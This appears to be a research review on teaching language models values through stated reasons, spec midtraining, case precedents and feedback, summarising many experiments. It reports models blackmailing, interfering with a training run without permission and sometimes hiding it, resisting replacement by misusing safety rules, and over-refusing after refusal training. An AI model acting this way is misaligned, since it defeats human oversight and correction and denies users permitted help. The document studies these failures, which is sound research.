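The most efficient training data had little in common with the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In one, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff have to approve any automated defence that might affect more than 10% of the network, but attackers now move faster than staff can approve defences, so he asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number. It explains that the decision needs people who know the grid and are accountable for the consequences, and suggests automating only the defences that are easy to reverse.

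| Training data | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right conduct in test-like scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios with fuller reasons, 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same with more data, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users without the final rewriting step | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. This matters more than the saving in data, because a model trained on test-like scenarios may learn little beyond how to behave in them. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

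To make the advice data, Claude first wrote an answer under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, training barely helped (last row of the table). Advice about a dilemma normally includes reasons, so including reasons was not enough. Rewriting may have produced better reasons, but it may also have improved the advice itself or its tone. The team could have separated these effects by training on the rewritten advice with the explanations deleted, but it reports no such test.

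Part of the benefit may come from stating how widely a behaviour applies. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model to put a box around its final answers, using only mathematics problems. After training on examples alone, the model mostly kept the habit to mathematics. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, without giving a reason, the habit spread to factual questions and gift advice.

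Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests, but new scenarios still expose problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a training run at a fictional AI project and gave them a history of objecting to it on ethical grounds. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the run without permission in 13 of 20 attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20. The Claude models always told the team about it, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 attempts. GPT-5.5 also intervened in 7, so Anthropic's training is probably not the only cause. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these counts don't indicate how common such failures are in practice. But a model that learns to act on ethical reasons may also act on them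 when its developers want it to object and then comply.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

The second study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), put the reasons in a separate stage of training. In this stage, called model spec midtraining, a developer takes a model that has learned only from general text and trains it on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and memos, that discuss its model spec. The developer then does ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. The study tested whether the documents affect what the model learns from those examples.

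In one experiment, two copies of a small Llama model learned from the same conversations to prefer some cheeses to others, for instance cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, much as the robot's training data was consistent with choosing either large boxes or red ones, and the stated reason seemed to determine which value the model learned.

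There is a simpler explanation. Documents that praise affordability may make a model favour cheap things whether or not it ever learns about cheese. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone changed the models less than the documents and the cheese conversations together. But two separate effects could add up to the same result. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore calculated how much more the documents did when the cheese training followed. If $T$ is how often a model favours the intended value, this is

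$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}}) - (T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}).$$

Suppose the documents raise $T$ from 40% to 55% on their own, and from 45% to 70% in models that also get the cheese training. Then $I = 25 - 15 = 10$ points, which is the part that depends on combining the reason with the examples. Baines and colleagues reproduced the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed and measured $I$ for six models:

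| Model | Affordability (points) | America (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly above zero, one is borderline, and five could be chance. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both values. So a stated reason can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a developer couldn't have predicted which reason would work on which model. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between these results may be noise.

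The wording of the documents also seems to matter. According to *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, The Decoder's news report on the study, the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

### When the model learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then on simple conversations of one question and one answer each. In the test, the models worked as email agents and discovered that the company might replace them.

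The main rival method was OpenAI's deliberative alignment. In its first stage, a model writes its reasoning about the relevant parts of the spec before answering. The developer then trains it on the reasoning and the answers, with the spec removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply the spec. The full method continues with reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues reproduced only the first stage. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models.

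| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retest | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberative alignment, first stage | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The main result holds up, although the documents' advantage on Qwen3 shrinks to three points. Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and got similar rates, but they reused the original midtrained models. Nobody has yet shown that a fresh set of documents would work equally well.

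Models trained on the documents and then on plain answers did better than models trained only on answers with written reasoning, so the documents helped even when the examples contained no written reasoning. This comparison is more informative than the gap between 48% and 5%. Deliberative alignment also trains on reasons, so that gap doesn't compare training on reasons with training on examples without them.

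Midtraining's advantage also depends on the amount of fine-tuning, which the team varied from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3, deliberative alignment needed about ten times as many examples to match midtraining, but with enough of them both methods came close to zero misalignment. Midtraining might still be ahead on a harder test, because this one could not show a difference once both scores were that low. Midtraining needs fewer examples, but a developer also has to generate and train on 41 million tokens of documents. That may be worthwhile for a reviewer who can judge only a few thousand cases.

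Mistaken examples weaken the effect quickly. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the answers in the fine-tuning data with answers that broke the spec, misalignment in the midtrained Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, it reached 65%. When they replaced 20%, even the midtrained model returned to its starting rate of 67%. Human reviewers could easily get 2% of cases wrong, but their mistakes would probably be less consistent than answers written to oppose the spec, and do less damage.

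### Explaining rules or adding more of them

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to compare three versions of a spec with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower subrules. The second and third versions were equally long, and the models for all three versions trained on the same number of tokens. The comparison therefore controls for the amount of text, unlike most of the experiments on critiques.

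Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned acts compared with the bare rules. They differed more in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
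|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations might help here because they make rules harder to misapply. If a rule against irreversible actions includes its purpose, which is to let people correct mistakes, a model can hardly use it to justify stopping people from replacing the model. A subrule would also close this loophole, but only if somebody had anticipated it. However, policy misuse is a property of the model's written reasoning. A model can stop citing its rules as an excuse and still do harm for other reasons, so these figures overstate the difference in conduct between the two longer specs.

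A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on three constitutions with the same rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from loyalty to America. When asked about their choices, the models trained on the second and third versions gave the reasons they had learned, but all three models scored about the same on tests of misalignment and honesty. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, all three produced arguments for getting around the rules about equally often.

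The two results may be compatible, because the two studies gave such different reasons. Li and colleagues explained what each rule was for. In their third constitution, Khursheed and colleagues told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting its products. That explains why a loyal American company would want the rule, but explains little about what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

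### Reciting a reason without acting on it

A model may be able to state a reason without having learned to act on it. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. Some models trained on documents about a charter that requires work to be shared fairly, and others on documents about choosing the cheapest crew. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest. When the two principles conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

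This experiment repeated the cheese experiment with a much larger model, and here the documents worked very well. A developer who predicted with 90% confidence that the first model would follow the charter would have had a Brier score of 0.09. But when the team changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the same forecast would have scored 0.71. Talking to the model would not have alerted the developer, because in conversation it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

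Rules that appeared only in the documents also carried over weakly. Two of the charter's seven clauses did not affect decisions in the fine-tuning examples. For those two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing anybody applying them, so much of it may have come from the examples in the documents rather than the explanations.

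Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. One version of the model quoted the charter in its reasoning, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months before the Anthropic studies, reported a similar failure. The researchers trained a model on 230,000 fictional accounts that showed AIs behaving well and gave their reasons for rejecting the alternative. After further training in reasoning, the model behaved no better on agentic tests than one that had not been trained on the accounts.

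Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models with better knowledge of the constitution tended to blackmail less. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's later training, by contrast, covered mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training to reinforce the earlier material. Even Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they may have learned some of the constitution as facts about someone else.

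Google DeepMind also adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. For weeks, its interpretability team got no positive results from midtraining. The early models could state the values in the documents but didn't reliably act on them in conversation. The final version of midtraining improved results on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all of them.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that such training can't establish a norm, because the data don't show how a model should act when nobody will notice. The same record of good behaviour fits both "never deceive users" and "never deceive users who might find out". Stating in a document that the norm holds in secret too, as Claude's constitution does, may not be enough, because the charter experiment shows that a model can know and even endorse a written rule while its choices follow something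 else.

### Would scores have done as well?

Neither of the May studies trained a comparison model on preference labels using the same cases and judge. Kutasov and colleagues did try selecting transcripts of good behaviour by their scores from Anthropic's own reward model, but this worked even worse than keeping every transcript in which the model behaved well. They suspect the reward model could not identify good behaviour in these situations. If so, the result is stronger evidence against that reward model than against scores in general.

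Google DeepMind ran a closer test. It paired each answer that showed a desired trait with one written without the trait in the prompt, and trained Gemini on the pairs. This sometimes worked slightly better than training it to imitate the good answers, but the training was harder to keep stable. Both methods used good answers written in the same way, so the experiment compares training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of stating reasons.

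Training on scores can also generalize widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that tested traits such as honesty and caution. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the list of criteria for that conversation, the assistant earns a higher score for retracting the claim clearly and for not inventing another citation. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model also improved on tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks.

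The model in that experiment learned from rewards, without having to read an explanation of why honesty matters. The criteria contained something like reasons, since they named what was right or wrong with an answer in that particular case. The scores could therefore reflect those judgments even though the model never saw the criteria. A score from a reviewer who checks an answer against written criteria may teach much more than the 3 out of 10 that began this comparison.

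More varied training data also helped, even without added reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests, left the users' messages unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Models trained on the mixture improved faster on the agentic tests. Variety may also explain some of the success of an advice dataset that covers copyright disputes and power grids.

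The reasons in both May studies came from a constitution or a spec, although developers have shown an interest in case law. Even the advice data, which most resembles a collection of reasoned rulings, began with Claude dividing the constitution into sections and inventing dilemmas to illustrate them, so the principles were settled before any case came up. The reviewer deciding whether to help Mr Hale's creditor starts with the case, and may not know how far her reason extends until the man looking for his former partner asks for help. She also writes one sentence, whereas the smallest successful dataset here contained three million tokens of carefully rewritten advice.

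## Do decided cases guide judgments better than written rules?

A developer can also start with cases and leave principles for later. Feng and colleagues, funded by OpenAI, tried the first stages of their proposed case repository on requests for legal advice.

They began with 33 seed cases, many of them questions from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users explains that the games are free and the company makes money from in-game purchases, advertising and selling user data. The owner asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

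Twenty legal experts then discussed the seed cases in six online workshops. For each case they considered five kinds of reply: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They explained which replies would be appropriate and which facts this depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether its users included children, what data it sold, whether its advertisers collected data too, and what its terms of service said. Feng and colleagues report that the workshops produced 28 dimensions, or kinds of relevant facts.

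GPT-4 next wrote variations of each case along one dimension. In its three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it only for themselves, or share it with the company. For Mr Hale's creditor, it might vary whether Mr Hale has moved away, is ignoring letters or is hiding from the user. If people judged every version, the point where their judgments changed would show which fact mattered, even if nobody gave a reason. But besides changing what the advertisers do, GPT-4 also added questions about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent to all three versions of the game company's question, though the owner had mentioned none of these.

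In the last stage, members of the public would rate how appropriate each reply was and how likely it was to harm them or other people who asked the same question. They could also edit cases that made no sense. The repository would store each case with these ratings. The experts' explanations would influence which variations GPT-4 wrote but would not be stored. Feng and colleagues had not yet run this stage or tested whether a repository improves an assistant's answers.

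### Deciding by precedent

Two members of that team did test whether past decisions help with new ones. The method of Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system uses these to find the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable. This reduces following and distinguishing to a click, because nobody has to say why a case applies.
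3. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the decision in the new case. The closest precedent breaks a tie. If nobody chose any precedents, the closest of the 15 cases decides.

Suppose moderators kept nine of 15 comments similar to a new one and removed the other six. If a reviewer thinks only two of the kept comments and four of the removed ones are comparable, the system removes the new comment by four votes to two.

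Chen and Zhang compared showing people decided cases with giving them written guidelines. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, in two groups, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both groups had seen toxic posts, and the second had also been targets of them. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks. A moderation decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating counted as correct if it matched the average rating from earlier raters with the same experience.

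| Group | People's gain from cases (points) | GPT-4 Turbo's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains in r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that the subreddit's moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which would leave less for precedents to clarify.

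The other gains are large, but some rest on very few cases. Each participant judged only ten, and the result for people in r/Coronavirus comes from a single set of ten comments. The comparison in the toxicity task also favoured past cases, because both groups of raters got the same written guidelines although the correct rating depended on the group. Only the past cases could show whether a group would call a particular insult a 3 or a 4. Each group could have had its own guidelines, but communities often leave such norms unwritten, which is a practical argument for using cases.

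### Why the precedents had to bind

After marking the precedents, participants gave their own decision, which could differ from the one the precedents produced. In the four groups where the method had helped, participants' own decisions were no more accurate than decisions made with guidelines. The people, cases and markings were the same, so the improvement came from letting the precedents determine the outcome. Similarly, examples in a prompt did little to help Ye and Benton's stand-in judges.

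Schauer's distinction between learning from a decision and obeying it fits this result well. The participants had just read 15 relevant decisions, yet their own opinions hardly improved. Asking whether a comment resembles one that moderators removed probably leaves less room for personal taste than asking whether it should be removed. The vote also combines several past decisions, so one odd decision has less influence on the result.

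The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole. Free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with guidelines, while decisions bound by precedent were only 3.3 points more accurate. Obeying precedents can therefore reduce accuracy when people have learned something from the cases that the vote doesn't capture.

The accuracy measure also favours methods that follow precedent, because the same moderators supplied both the precedents and the correct answers. If those moderators had been wrong about a whole class of comments, the method would have repeated their mistake, and its answers would have been counted as correct.

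### Is copying the nearest cases enough?

If the vote accounts for so much of the result, a simpler system could skip the marking and copy the majority decision among the nearest cases. Chen and Zhang plotted this baseline but reported no numbers for it and no test of the difference, so it is unclear how much the marking adds.

A system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, suggests that copying past decisions can work well. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system sorts posts that set men and women against each other into four levels of risk. For each new post, the system finds the 16 nearest posts in a library of 40,000 labelled by expert moderators. Each labelled post counts as a vote if its similarity to the new post meets a cut-off set for that labelled post. If none meets its cut-off, a person decides.

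This system sorted 84% of posts correctly, averaged over the four levels. A model fine-tuned for the task was correct on 77%, and the same model without fine-tuning, given the written policy in its prompt, on 50%. Four new exemptions to the policy then changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. With the affected cases relabelled, the system still scored 83%, while the fine-tuned model, which presumably still reflected the old labels, fell to 66%. The system needed no retraining, but the company had to relabel thousands of posts to make a change that would take a few sentences in a rulebook.

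The vote worked well only because the system had a good measure of similarity. On a balanced set of safe and unsafe posts, accuracy was 67% when the system compared the original posts directly. It rose to 87% when another model, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, first reduced each post to its most suspicious phrases, its main claim, its topic and its type of expression. Schauer said that treating like cases alike requires somebody to supply the standard of likeness, and here much of that standard came from the annotations.

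### Cases alongside rules

A developer with a model spec would normally use cases together with rules, so it helps to know what each adds to the other. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that choose from a list of answers instead of generating text. The models had to pick the rule a comment had broken, if any. The table shows how often Jev was exactly right.

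| Jev received | Answers allowed | Reddit, six communities | Facebook hate-speech policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | all rules | 52.7% | 29.4% |
| Written rules and five similar cases | all rules | 65.1% | 51.6% |
| Five similar cases | rules broken in those cases | 72.5% | 50.9% |
| Five similar cases and written rules | rules broken in those cases | 71.1% | 50.8% |

In every row, the model could also answer "no rules broken". A shorter list of answers makes guessing easier, so the fair comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two. Adding cases to the rules raised Jev's accuracy by 12 and 22 points, but adding rules to the cases did not help.

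Other results were weaker. On a broader Reddit test, cases raised Jev's accuracy by only five points, to 53.6%, where always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Cases made Laya slightly worse on the six communities but improved it from 6% to 16% on the Facebook policy.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, examined what models take from a past case when they also have a written policy. They gave models 65 borderline requests for things like refunds and repairs, each with three near-copies that had decisions attached. In one request, an Airbnb guest complains that the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a refund in three of six runs. The team then added three complaints that the policy clearly excludes, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour.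 The model never approved the refund when those complaints were labelled unsuccessful, and always approved it when they were labelled successful.

Switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points across all the requests. The effect fell to 22 points when the model was warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence. A system that shows such a model past rulings therefore also spreads the mistakes in them.

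Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models in the test, showed no sign of following the labels, but the facts of the past cases still affected them, often in the wrong direction. When the team removed the labels, all six Claude and GPT models approved the new request less often alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. Ten minutes of hot water may look like a minor inconvenience next to a stay with no running water. A human judge could make the same mistake, but under Horty's logic, the success of a stronger earlier claim is no reason to reject a weaker one.

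Yao and colleagues also had three people decide 40 of the requests from the written policy alone, and the three reached a verdict on 39. Compared with using the policy alone, receiving correctly labelled cases from a searchable store lowered the models' agreement with these verdicts by 20 points for Opus and 15 for Sol. Strong models may therefore do better with rules alone, at least when the precedents are near-copies with more extreme facts. The team wrote all the stored cases for the experiment and chose requests that DeepSeek found borderline, so ordinary records might mislead these models less. Even so, current models may not gain from precedents as GPT-4 Turbo did.

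### Writing clearer rules

Defenders of rules can reply that Chen and Zhang used ordinary guidelines, which nobody had tried to make precise. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats ambiguity as something drafters can reduce and interpreters can control, as legislatures and courts do.

They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules, and asked five open models whether the replies in real conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. To measure disagreement, let $p$ be the share of interpreters who say that a reply complies. The entropy is then

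$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41.

For the first remedy, rewriting the rule, the team had one model judge each conversation in twelve ways, using methods of interpretation adapted from law. One method reads a rule narrowly, for example, and another reads it broadly in light of its purpose. A second model received conversations that had caused strong disagreement and proposed ten new wordings in each round, and the team kept the wording with the lowest average entropy. In another version, reinforcement learning trained the second model to reduce disagreement while changing as little of the text as possible. These are three of the five rules, with average entropy on 5,000 new conversations:

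| Original rule | Entropy | Rewritten rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

The second remedy keeps the rule unchanged and tells every model to interpret it by the same method. Across the five rules tested this way, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. But the methods that helped differed from rule to rule, so a developer can't choose a single method for the whole constitution.

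Both remedies make interpreters agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may depart from what its drafters intended. Interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether a cake recipe obeys the original rule, because a recipe does nothing to oppose torture. The recipe clearly obeys the new rule, but that rule no longer requires an assistant to oppose anything. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. The new privacy rule also leaves open whether finding Mr Hale's address for a creditor would infringe his privacy, and twelve interpreters could all get that case wrong.

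A few decided cases could guard against this. If the reviewer has ruled that the assistant should help Mr Hale's creditor, a wording that leads to a refusal fails, even if the models interpret it consistently. He et al. already use difficult conversations to find ambiguities, so they would only need to add the correct decisions. Clearer rules might also have reduced the advantage that Chen and Zhang found for cases, but the two experiments can't show whether they would have, because one measured agreement between interpreters and the other measured agreement with a community's decisions.

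### Precedents that come with reasons

The past cases in Chen and Zhang's experiment came with decisions but no reasons, so the results support deciding by cases but are not evidence for giving reasons. To judge whether an earlier removal applied to a new comment, participants first had to guess why the moderators had removed the earlier one. For example, one comment in the study invites readers to join a chat server for a game. If moderators had removed a similar invitation because it was advertising, that decision would apply here, but it might not if they had removed it for being off topic.

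The library at Xiaohongshu stores a reason with each decision, but only for people who audit the system, and the vote doesn't use it. The cases that Mazzoni and Failla used came closer to reasoned rulings, because each removal named the rule that the comment had broken. When arbitrary codes replaced the names of Facebook's policies, Jev's accuracy rose slightly, from 50.9% to 52.5%, so the wording of these short reasons evidently added little. However, the codes still showed which cases moderators had decided on the same ground, and that may be the most useful part of such a reason.

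Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, combined cases with written reasoning in training. They had small open models reason about harmful requests, using a prompt that contained either a detailed safety code or illustrative cases with a brief instruction to respect social norms and the law. They trained each model on 500 examples of its own reasoning and answers, then attacked it with a program that rewords a harmful request until the model complies.

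| Training | Llama-3-8B complied | Deepthought-8B complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 84% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 37% | 51% |
| Reasoning from the detailed code | 38% | 80% |
| Reasoning from cases | 30% | 79% |

Reasoning from cases did better than reasoning from the code, though only slightly on Deepthought-8B. Training on refusals without reasoning protected that model far more, but it also made both models refuse many more harmless requests. Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward refusals that included some reasoning. This reduced Llama's rate to 20%, and the model still answered 89% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

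The experiment shortened the rules as well as adding cases, so the improvement may have come from the shorter instruction. Every request in the training data was also harmful, and the reinforcement learning gave full marks for any refusal that included reasoning, sound or not. A model could therefore earn full marks without learning to distinguish a creditor's request from a stalker's. In the published samples, the reasoning that is supposed to draw on cases does not cite any.

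## When do written reasons mislead the learner?

Rewarding unsound reasoning, as Jin and colleagues did, can mislead a model, but so can sound feedback if the model applies it in the wrong places.

### Feedback that spreads too far

A user who tells an assistant "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" presumably still wants them in messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can respect such limits. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations, writing half themselves and generating the rest with GPT-4. They then used each one to change a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

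Their remedy, C3PO, turns a single sentence of feedback into a training set.

1. GPT-4 writes prompts that the feedback covers. If the feedback asks for bare code in reply to Python questions, one such prompt requests a queue class in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Unrelated prompts, such as one about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing dataset.
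3. The model answers every prompt. Where the feedback applies, it also writes a revised answer that follows it.
4. Training makes the model favour the revision on the prompts that the feedback covers, and reproduce its old answers on all the others.

The loss adds these two aims together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{covered}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}(\text{near misses}).$$

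Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The copying loss is low when the model is still likely to give its old answer, and the two $\lambda$s set how much weight this loss gets.

In the table below, adherence runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the changed model follows the feedback than the original did. Spillover is the size of the change on prompts that the feedback doesn't cover, so it should be zero.

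| Method | Adherence | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating the revisions, and old answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Preference labels have this problem too. The pairs in the fifth row contained no written feedback, yet they caused the most spillover. They all came from prompts that the feedback covered, so the data didn't show the model where the feedback stopped applying. C3PO used the same pairs and added cases in which the model's behavior shouldn't change.

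The method depends on GPT-4 to identify where the feedback applies. That is easy when the feedback mentions "emails to my boss", but "because the user must serve legal papers" doesn't mention people in hiding. GPT-4 might well class the request from the man looking for his former partner as one the assistant should help with. The reviewer could catch this error by reading the sorted prompts before training. The experiment used instructions as feedback, not reasons, so it doesn't show whether giving a reason reduces or increases spillover.

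Newer models still have trouble with such limits. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests models whose memory contains a user's preferences, only some of which suit the task. In the worst case, the rate of misapplied preferences reached 86%. Models seemed to apply all preferences more or less strongly instead of selecting the ones that fitted. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models label each preference "apply" or "suppress" as well as write an answer, and attributes the problem to that decision. Both studies put the preferences in the model's input, so neither measures how far the effects of training on a critique spread in a current model. However, Hunter and colleagues found side effects when they trained models on single traits, which suggests that the problem persists in training too.

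### Reasons for choices nobody made

A reviewer may also be wrong about why she preferred an answer. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

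In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent more irritating, and said that it had made them dislike him. The accent was the same in both versions, so their dislike of him must have made it irritating. A reviewer who dislikes a refusal might similarly complain that its tone is curt.

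Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but that no research programme had continued their work.

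Experiments that swap people's choices detect false reasons more directly. In the first, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure researchers call choice blindness. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons they gave for the rejected faces were about as certain, specific and emotional as their genuine reasons.

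People can also defend moral opinions they never expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed 160 people in a park and used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. People missed about a third of the reversals even on statements they had completely agreed or disagreed with.

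Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people comparing AI answers. Fifty participants each judged 20 pairs. After four of these, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

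A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence of what led to a choice. The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary annotation involves no swaps.

### How much do people know about their own choices?

Some psychologists doubt that people are blind to the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, but could later identify 84% from a sheet of all the pairs. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces by three points out of ten. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when asked later for their original rating, they gave the altered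 one in only 3% of trials.

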